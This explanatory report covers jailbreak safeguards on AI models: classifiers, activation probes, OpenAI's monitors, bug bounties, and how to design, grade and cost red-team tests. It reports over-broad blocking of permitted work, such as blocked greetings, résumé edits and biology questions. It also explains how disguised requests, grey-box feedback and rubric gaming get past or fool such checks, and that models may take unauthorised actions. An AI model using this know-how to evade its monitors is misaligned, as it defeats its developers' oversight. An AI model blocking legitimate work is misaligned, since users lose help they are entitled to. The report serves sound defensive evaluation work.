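In an automated test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Someone drawing prompts at random from that set would need about 23 attempts for each success instead of one or two. The prompts were fixed in advance, but a person who sees what gets blocked can adapt.

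The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the service by 23.7 per cent. These figures come from an improved version trained on chemical weapons. Human testers attacked an earlier prototype that refused far more harmless requests, so the resistance to their attacks and these modest increases were measured on different systems.

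### Reading the exchange as a whole

Classifiers that check the request and the answer separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the two are read together. "Use the second one, but double the amount" could come from a cake recipe or from dangerous instructions, and a classifier that sees only the answer can't tell which. Cunningham and colleagues found that two families of attack, reconstruction and obfuscation, exploited this weakness. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone and then checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Per query, human testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the new system less than half as often as in the previous one.

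These kinds of attack also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49 and 32.3 per cent under two of the attacks. If errors were independent, an attacker who needed correct answers to five such questions in a row would get them 22 per cent of the time from the ordinary model, and about 3 or 0.4 per cent of the time under the two attacks. This makes a jailbreak harder to use, particularly for novices.

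A developer cannot count on a jailbreak making the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce performance less, since the two they measured had such different effects on it. OpenAI found one such jailbreak with its own automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it.

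The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front that uses roughly a third of the compute of the main one. It screens every exchange and passes on about a tenth of them. If the first check takes one unit of compute and the full check takes three, screening 1,000 exchanges takes 1,000 units for the first check and 300 for the 100 full checks, compared with 3,000 for running the full check on everything. The first classifier can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

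In that example, the cheap stage accounts for 77 per cent of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their next step was to replace it with something that costs almost nothing. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read and what it is about to write. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

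p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights, b for a constant and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this small sum.

A probe that scores every token separately can produce false alarms in long answers. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one. The researchers therefore average the scores over a sliding window during training, so that the probe flags something only when several neighbouring tokens score high. They also found that probes and ordinary classifiers tend to detect different things. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic, and doubtful cases go to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. An attacker then has to evade both the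 classifier, which examines the text, and the probe, which examines the model's internal state, at the same time. This should make a jailbreak more expensive to discover.

Cunningham and colleagues report a more than 40-fold reduction in computing compared with the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used more computing than the pair it replaced, so the reduction compared with the pair is nearer 27-fold. The last column of the table assumes that the pair added 23.7 per cent to the model's computing, as in 2025. It is only a rough guide, because the classifiers and the models they guarded had since changed.

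| System | Cost relative to the older pair | Approximate extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 1 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 36% |
| Two stages | 0.28 | 7% |
| Two stages with probes | 0.04 | 1% |

Anthropic still uses this design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and passes what it flags to a trained classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts step by step, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

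### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner identifies which threat category, if any, the response falls into, and blocks dangerous responses. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers that can pause an answer while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful. Because a false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly, OpenAI can make these classifiers more sensitive than it could if they ended the answer.

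On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitors caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI also reports separate cybersecurity figures of 74.9 per cent for prompts and 79.8 per cent for answers. If these figures describe the same examples and the two checks failed independently, both would have missed about 5 per cent of cases. They actually missed 19.4 per cent, so checking prompts as well as answers caught less than one percentage point more than checking answers alone. In biology, independent checks would have missed about 1.3 per cent, but the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. The two checks often miss the same cases, so multiplying the failure rates of separate layers would make the combined safeguards look stronger than they are.

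Skilled testers with inside information also got past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests.

Astra kept this arrangement, and most of the changes add to it. Besides the stronger refusals, OpenAI now applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers higher risk and gives the monitors more context on those users. A new monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something nobody authorised. That is a different danger from jailbreaks, but the monitor affects users in the same way. OpenAI says the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

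### The safety margin and the weaker model

An example helps explain Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent harmfulness, and a disguise lowers any score by 25. A request for ransomware that would normally score 85 now scores 60. It would get past a blocking threshold of 70 but not one of 50, so the lower threshold would force the attacker to find a better disguise. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request scoring between 50 and 70.

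In Anthropic's July 2026 account of the cyber classifiers, the margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks a large fraction. It treats blocks on benign work, such as log analysis, as probable false positives.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Honest users still get an answer, though a less capable one, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. An attacker whose request is blocked gets only what the weaker model would have provided anyway. In Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not try to evade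 the classifiers in those tests, so the results measure coverage, not resistance to jailbreaks.

OpenAI offers a similar fallback for GPT-5.6. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can click a button to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### After the conversation

A jailbreak that gets past every real-time check still leaves a record. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a member of staff. It may add monitoring, block more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access or ban the account. Reviewers can look for a pattern that no single message would show, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits.

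Business customers complicate this, because thousands of people may reach the model through one company's app. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

Account review makes a jailbreak more expensive to use, because an attacker needs a new account, and perhaps a new identity, after each ban. It also makes it harder to keep a technique working. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, so an attacker cannot count on an old technique working again on a new model. An attacker who spreads harmless-looking steps over several accounts and products is harder to catch, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this case.

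### The cost to harmless users

Because the services are large, even the low published refusal rates affect many harmless requests. Out of 10 million such requests, a system that wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent stops 38,000, and one that wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent stops 5,000. The 2026 classifiers have the lower rate, so on these figures they wrongly block 33,000 fewer requests.

The two rates are only roughly comparable because the researchers measured them differently. The 0.38 is the rise in refusals after Sharma and colleagues added classifiers for chemical weapons. The 0.05 is the share of traffic flagged by a system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran that system in shadow mode, so it recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues present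 the lower rate as an improvement, and there probably was a large one, but 7.6-fold is only a rough estimate of its size.

False positives also make account review harder. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive along with the 10 million harmless ones, and each system catches 950 of the harmful ones. About one flagged request in six is harmful at the lower false positive rate, compared with one in 41 at the higher rate. Staff who open 40 harmless conversations for each harmful one will either work slowly or start to ignore the flags.

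If blocks were random, someone who sends 50 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 40 days at an error rate of 0.05 per cent, and about once every five days at 0.38 per cent. In practice, specialists in the fields the safeguards cover are wrongly blocked more often.

Fable 5's users complained soon after the launch. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a summary of reporting by The Register, mentions bug reports about blocked greetings and other harmless messages, a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé, and laboratory-management software that had nothing to do with research. The headline is misleading because Anthropic's figure of under 5 per cent covers every session with a fallback, not just those that began with a greeting. The bug reports show what kinds of mistakes users encountered but not how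 common each was.

Anthropic said in its launch post that it aimed to reduce false positives after the release. It later apologised for getting the balance wrong with a separate set of safeguards, which interfered with work on building advanced AI models without telling the user. In the apology, reproduced on Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic agreed to make these safeguards visible and warned that this would bring more false positives for a while, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. It also said it was adjusting the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests.

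With any classifier, telling users that a request was blocked lets them rephrase it or appeal, but it also tells attackers something about where the boundary lies. This makes a bypass slightly easier to find, and a wider margin is one way to make it harder again.

The biology classifiers improved most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and generated new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier caused about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks, with the largest reductions for questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

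Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no figure for how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification rather than a narrower safety margin. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

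Anthropic kept a wide margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, but it now allows users to ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where an attacker without the source code would have to look. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5 has.

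## How to run an external red-team test for universal jailbreaks

Developers run external red-team tests to find out what a skilled person can do with time to experiment. People outside the company get permission to try to defeat the safeguards, and they report what they find. The best documented test is Anthropic's first bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, which ran for two months in 2024–25. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to ten target queries. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak.

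Organisers should settle the questions, the pass mark and the payments before anyone starts, because changing them halfway through makes the results hard to interpret.

### The harm and the target queries

Organisers first choose which type of harm to test for. Sharma and colleagues limited their bounty to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the domain their classifiers covered. A narrow scope lets testers concentrate and makes answers easier to grade, but the result covers only that domain. Cybersecurity is harder to scope because so much of the work is dual use. If a test asks for tasks that Anthropic would rank as low-risk or benign, testers will report many successes that would help an attacker very little.

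The target queries have to resemble what a real attacker would ask, but they also have to be safe enough to show to hundreds of strangers. Sharma and colleagues describe their ten queries as "non-infohazardous", which roughly means that the information would do little harm if it spread. One way to write such a query is to ask about a step that the classifier's rules forbid but that published sources already explain. This tests the safeguards on a realistic request without teaching a successful tester anything new. However, the safeguards may work better or worse on more dangerous questions that the test leaves out.

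The choice of queries strongly affected the bounty's results. Participants jailbroke the most resistant query in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. If a universal jailbreak must answer all ten queries, one very hard query can decide the outcome, and replacing it with an easier one could make a failed technique qualify. Sharma and colleagues recommend queries that malicious people would need answered.

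Organisers also have to check that the model is able to complete the test tasks. For the tests before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the ability. If an unprotected model completes each of eight tasks 80 per cent of the time, it will complete all eight in a single run only 17 per cent of the time. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard would therefore still fall short in 83 per cent of runs, and the organisers might wrongly credit the safeguards.

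### Who does the testing

An open bounty brings in people with many different skills. Anthropic ran its first one through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and received 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. Fewer than half became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Reporting only the number invited would therefore make the test look more than twice as large as it was.

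Contracted specialists suit tests that need particular skills or a fixed number of hours. Before Fable 5's launch, the company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a single ransomware task, without success. Trajectory Labs, another company, got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but its method did not work as a universal jailbreak. Government institutes have their own specialists and do not rely on the developer for income, so their findings are more independent.

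A bounty alone can miss universal jailbreaks that other testers find. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their two-stage classifiers, bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty then found more than one, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Developers who can afford it should therefore use both kinds of tester, however many queries the bounty attracts.

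### What access to give

Testers with more access find weaknesses faster, but their results are further from what an ordinary user could achieve. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the safeguards worked. For most of the programme, they also told participants which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. The bounty's result is more impressive because a novice attacker would have neither advantage.

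Participants in the bounty before Fable 5's launch could not connect their own software directly to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block and try a different next step. Anthropic lists both restrictions as reasons for less confidence in the result, because a real attacker with a paid account might face neither.

Participants could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. Cyber tests need a rule like this because otherwise a participant could have an unprotected model write the malicious code, ask the tested model to save the file, and claim a jailbreak.

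Organisers must also decide whether to exempt testers' accounts from suspension, because testers will trigger the safeguards constantly and the developer's normal enforcement would soon suspend them. The accounts need an exemption if the aim is to test the classifiers. For a test of the whole system, organisers should leave suspensions in force and record how many accounts each technique used up, because unrecorded suspensions will make the classifiers look stronger than they are.

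### What to pay

In the first bounty, Anthropic based each payment on how many queries a tester got answered. It paid out $95,000 in total, including $50 for each response to a survey about working hours. That comes to about $20 an hour at the paper's central estimate of the time spent, and no tester was guaranteed to earn anything.

A large maximum prize may still be too small to attract the best people. Suppose a specialist charges $150 an hour and expects a universal jailbreak to take 40 hours. They would earn $6,000 for that time at their normal rate, so a $15,000 prize is attractive only if they think their chance of winning is at least 40 per cent. With a $35,000 prize, the required chance falls to 17 per cent. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a follow-up test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and Cunningham and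 colleagues later raised it to $35,000.

How a prize is divided can also affect how strong the attacks are. Participants in the first bounty got paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The lack of extra pay for full detail weakens their finding that nobody got more than six fully detailed answers. Cunningham and colleagues responded by paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. They also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached three quarters of the unrestricted model's detail.

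Hourly pay works better than a bounty when a target is so difficult that people give up. In a private bounty on Fable 5, participants made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. Anthropic then continued the work at an hourly rate, partly to keep them interested. But hourly pay does not reward a breakthrough, so combining wages and prizes probably works best.

### How to count the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimated how long each tester worked by dividing time into equal blocks and counting every block in which the tester sent at least one query. With ten-minute blocks, someone who sends queries at 2:01, 2:08 and 2:31 has worked in two blocks, or 20 minutes. The total time between a tester's first and last message would overstate the work because it includes lunch and sleep.

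The estimated total time depends heavily on block length, since short blocks leave out time spent thinking between queries and long ones include breaks. The researchers asked 69 participants how long they had worked and chose the block length whose estimates best matched their answers. To gauge the method's error, they repeatedly fitted it to 45 of those participants and checked it on the other 24.

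This produced a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" matches the lower end of the interval, rounded down. That figure suits a cautious claim about how much testing took place, while 4,720 is the best single estimate. The true total could still be lower than either figure, because the method relies on self-reported hours, which people may overstate. Excluding queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed them changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

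Comparisons between tests should use the same kind of figure. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method, with five-minute blocks, to estimate that their final campaign took 1,736 hours. That estimate should be compared with 4,720, not "over 3,000", which would make the two tests look closer in size than they probably were.

### How to grade the answers

A grader has to decide whether an answer would help somebody, not just whether the model refused. Anthropic's method compares each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the same query. As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf.

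The organisers first ask the helpful-only model the question several times. Another model picks out the points that most of the answers share, such as the proportion of water to flour, the rising time and the oven temperature. It leaves out general advice, such as washing one's hands, and words that already appear in the question. The remaining points form a rubric of perhaps 12 items.

The organisers then mark the helpful-only answers against the rubric. If these score ten points on average, a tester's answer needs five to reach half that detail. The pass mark depends on this average rather than the length of the rubric, so no tester has to outdo the unrestricted model. Cunningham and colleagues' higher mark of 75 per cent would need eight points, because seven and a half rounds up.

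In the bounty, testers also supplied plain-text versions of any disguised answers so that the grader could read them. They had to include the ID number of each message. When a report passed on at least two queries, the organisers used those numbers to retrieve the original exchange and regrade it, which made it hard to submit an invented answer.

Participants sent in 113 reports. The organisers set aside 28, mostly because they did not qualify or attacked the wrong domain, and analysed the other 85. Nine reports got more than six queries answered with at least half the detail the helpful-only model gave, but none reached ten. When the researchers required as much detail as that model gave, no report got more than five answers. The often-quoted maximum of six combines all the reports from one person.

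### When to stop, and the February 2025 demonstration

Anthropic ran a second test from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which Sharma and colleagues invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers guarded against chemical weapons requests. Participants had to pass eight questions, arranged as levels. According to Anthropic's 13 February update, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. The same number passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed it.

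Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. A second case was borderline, because the participant had to change the technique considerably for some questions and feed the model parts of the last answer. The other two got all eight answers by methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

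If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreak. Participants had spent about 2,600 hours by then, assuming they worked at a steady rate. A fixed end date is still better than stopping when the results look good, but organisers should extend a test if participants are getting closer to the pass mark near the end.

Feedback is probably the main reason the demonstration and the earlier bounty had different outcomes, since both involved similar amounts of work. Bounty participants could usually resubmit a report once, while people in the demonstration could keep adjusting their answers and resubmitting them to an automatic grader. Anthropic points out that an attacker would have to follow the instructions in the real world to learn whether they were any good.

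The systems also differed. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product. The demonstration covered a narrower domain and had eight questions instead of ten. It came after Anthropic had developed less restrictive classifiers, though the update gives no refusal rate for the system that participants attacked. Prize money probably mattered less. Anthropic did not announce prizes until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

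Chance may also explain some of the difference. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours on average in both tests, testers would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two results therefore do not prove that the prototype was stronger, although its refusal rate gives good reason to think so.

A developer can also match the length of a test to the claim it wants to make. Anthropic wrote that it expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". To test that claim, a developer would hire such experts and give them at least several days with the final system.

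### Retesting after changes

Any significant change to the model, the classifiers or the software that connects them can introduce a new weakness, so a result applies only to the version that testers attacked. The easiest check is to replay old attacks. Cunningham and colleagues kept about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training, and ran new classifiers on them. If they had trained on the same people's attacks, the classifiers might have learned those people's habits and scored too well.

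Replayed attacks cannot adapt to a new defence, so people have to test the defence as well. For their later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight target queries and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. This improved the quality of the reports. It also showed participants how the grading worked, which could help someone score points without extracting anything useful.

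Cunningham and colleagues' final campaign tested the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which got answers to more than five of the eight queries. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of any system they evaluated, but there is little evidence that the system was stronger than the version just before it. Participants had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in that version over 569,000 attempts. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48 per cent of the time. The campaign shows that the new, cheaper system was not obviously weaker, which was useful for Anthropic to know, but not that it was stronger.

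Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions for breaking AI safeguards. Most of the effort went into a public bounty. By 5 June 2026, the bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two techniques that each completed a single task. Both worked on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

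The estimate of 1,000 hours seems reasonable. 100,000 attempts would take about 880 hours at the rate of attempts in the 2026 campaign on Sonnet 4.5, and about 1,230 hours at the rate of chats in the public demonstration.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but each model needs its own activation probe. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself. It received 2,000 submissions, and Anthropic says that identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of submissions.

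| Test | System that testers attacked | Estimated hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, 2024–25 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,720 | More than six of ten queries, but not all ten |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Chemical weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,700 | One universal jailbreak on eight queries, and one borderline |
| 2026 campaign | Two-stage classifiers with probes on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | More than five of eight queries, but not all eight |
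| Fable 5 public bounty, to June 2026 | Similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 | Two techniques that each completed one task |

Trajectory Labs' work on the Firefox task shows why the final version of the safeguards should be tested separately. The company developed its technique on an earlier version of the Fable safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Replaying the old technique unchanged would have failed and made the flaw look fixed.

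### How a test can mislead

Lax grading makes safeguards look weaker than they are. In the first bounty, many of the highest-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the rubric. Some testers reworded a query until it asked about something harmless but related. Others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the rubric's items. In the sourdough example, a long general essay on baking might earn five points without telling anyone how to make the loaf. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than their scores implied.

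Organisers can run the same prompts on a helpful-only model to see how many would fail without safeguards. In a random sample from the bounty, only about 16 per cent succeeded on that model. The researchers think testers had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the rubric required. Counting these failures as blocked attacks would overstate what the classifiers contributed. A fairer measure is the drop in success rate from about 14 per cent with refusal training alone to 0.5 per cent with both classifiers added.

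Strict grading is more dangerous than lenient grading because it can hide a real jailbreak. During the public demonstration, the automatic grader sometimes refused to mark an answer, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid harmful material. It refused about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 per cent of all submissions, and most participants tried again.

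Small grading errors matter more when people cannot retry. If a grader wrongly fails 2 per cent of good answers, a technique that works on all ten queries has an 18 per cent chance of having at least one answer wrongly failed and missing the pass mark. Organisers can find such errors by having a specialist read a sample of failed answers, starting with reports that missed the pass mark by one answer.

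A test can also be flawed because its target queries are unlike real misuse. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic describing the tasks in its internal automated test as "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server. The automated attacker completed 5.4 per cent of tasks on Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent on Opus 4.8. These figures are useful for comparing the two models but are weak evidence of what would happen in a long attack on a company's network. Queries in a chat window have a similar limit, because an attacker may let the model run software and correct its own mistakes. A specialist can often spot this fault by asking what someone could do with answers to every query on the list.

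Problems with testers' pay or accounts show up in the activity logs. If participants drop out early, spend only a few hours each or stop soon after their first blocked query, they may fail to find jailbreaks because they did not try hard enough. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users who had 5 per cent or less of their queries blocked, since they might have been using the free access for ordinary work. Including those users would have added harmless queries to the total and made vulnerabilities look rarer.

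Differences between the tested and released versions are easiest to see in their false positive rates. After the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues built improved classifiers with the same rules on weapons. These refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 44 per cent for the prototype. The improved classifiers also did better against attacks from the bounty, but the researchers note that nobody had designed those attacks for the new system. A company that advertised the improved version by citing the prototype's 4,720 hours of testing would be relying on results from a much stricter system.

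Developers also choose which results to emphasise. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, said that Fable 5 had been through internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing. Readers can't judge from that list how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, was more specific, citing "over 1,000 hours" of bounty testing and saying that outside organisations had also failed to find a universal jailbreak. Only the much longer system card explains that most of the bounty attempts were on Opus 4.8.

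The system card also reports interim findings from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers took only hours to develop a technique that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the technique sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, but not reliably for a complete one. A few days later, Quartz (2026) summarised Anthropic's position as being that testers, including the institute's, had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The claim is defensible if "universal" means completing long tasks. The institute's technique might have qualified as universal under a rule based on answers to separate questions, like the one in the 2025 bounty.

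The developer often decides whether a reported success counts. After Fable 5's launch, Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. That may well be right, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. They would have more reason to trust such a decision if someone independent of the developer had applied a pass mark published before the test began.

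## How to measure the cost of finding one

A search for a universal jailbreak uses several resources at once, so its cost can be measured in several ways. Suppose a specialist who charges $150 an hour works on a model for 40 hours, sends it 2,000 prompts at five cents each, and rents a graphics processor (GPU) for 100 hours at $2 an hour. A report could give the cost of discovery as 40 expert hours, 2,000 attempts, 100 GPU-hours or $6,300, or as $300 if it leaves out the specialist's fee. Published results use all of these measures.

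| Measure | What it counts | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Time that skilled people spend searching | Their earlier practice, their tools and any inside information |
| Money | Charges for using the model, and sometimes wages | Building the attack software and replacing suspended accounts |
| Computing | Processor time for an automated search | The quality of the search method and the work of designing it |
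| Attempts | Prompts or conversations sent to the model | The length of each attempt and the skill behind it |

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the number of hours experts needed to find universal jailbreaks. The institute's testers had found one in every system they examined, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They could therefore compare the strength of safeguards by how long each search took, but not by whether it succeeded.

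The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. Once the expert had found them, the two attacks worked about equally well. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence at several companies, including real-time monitoring, and to more effort on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

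But the two times measure different kinds of work. In ten minutes the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so that figure excludes the time someone else took to discover it. The expert spent the seven hours developing a new technique. If the first developer had fixed the public weakness a day earlier, the expert would have needed a new technique there too, and the gap might have been much smaller. Ten minutes is still the right figure for judging the danger at the time, since attackers can also look up what others have published.

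Two models also don't establish a rate of growth. The comparison doesn't support a forecast that the time will rise 40-fold every six months, which would turn seven hours into 280 after half a year and 11,200 after a full year. It also covers biology, one of the domains that developers defend most heavily.

Protection had improved much less elsewhere. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute often found safeguards against biological misuse much harder to get past than safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were very quick to break, because people who download a model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any separate monitor.

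According to the UK AI Security Institute, the differences between developers mostly reflect how much effort each puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to protect. A monitor built for one kind of misuse may do nothing about another, and requests with few harmless uses are easier to block. A developer that reports only the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse is probably reporting its best result. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on hard science questions explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

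### How access changes what the hours mean

The institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's models concerned cybersecurity, and the jailbreaks took little time to develop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for that model in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak also worked in long exchanges where the model acted step by step. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and the test produced no figure for the released version.

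For GPT-5.6, the institute and OpenAI worked in rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, without seeming to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks found, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. If the changes had made such jailbreaks much rarer, later rounds should have taken longer. OpenAI gives no times for individual rounds, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

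The testers had grey-box access, meaning inside information that an ordinary user lacks. They could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. They could also read the reasoning of the safety reasoner, the slower model that decides whether to block a response. An ordinary attacker sees that no answer arrived but often cannot tell which safeguard stopped it.

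Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries a search takes. Opening a combination lock with four dials of ten digits takes about 5,000 tries on average if you learn only whether the lock has opened, but about 22 if each dial clicks at its correct digit. A classifier's label is a much vaguer clue than a click, so the lock exaggerates the advantage of testers who see the label. Still, the hours they need depend partly on information that real attackers don't have.

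Hours with grey-box access are therefore best read as a low estimate of the time the same experts would need with the public product. Nobody can work out from the published results how much longer they would need. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving one team full feedback and a similarly skilled team only ordinary access, then publish both times. It gives a figure of six hours for the GPT-5.5 test but does not describe the testers' access, so that figure cannot be used to tell whether GPT-5.6 was easier or harder to break.

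A tester's experience also shortens the reported time. Four private companies tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, with similar inside information. OpenAI says these companies build up knowledge from one launch to the next. If a tester practises on earlier versions for 200 hours and then breaks the new one in six, the published time will be six hours. An equally talented newcomer might need most of the 206 hours.

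### What an empty search can prove

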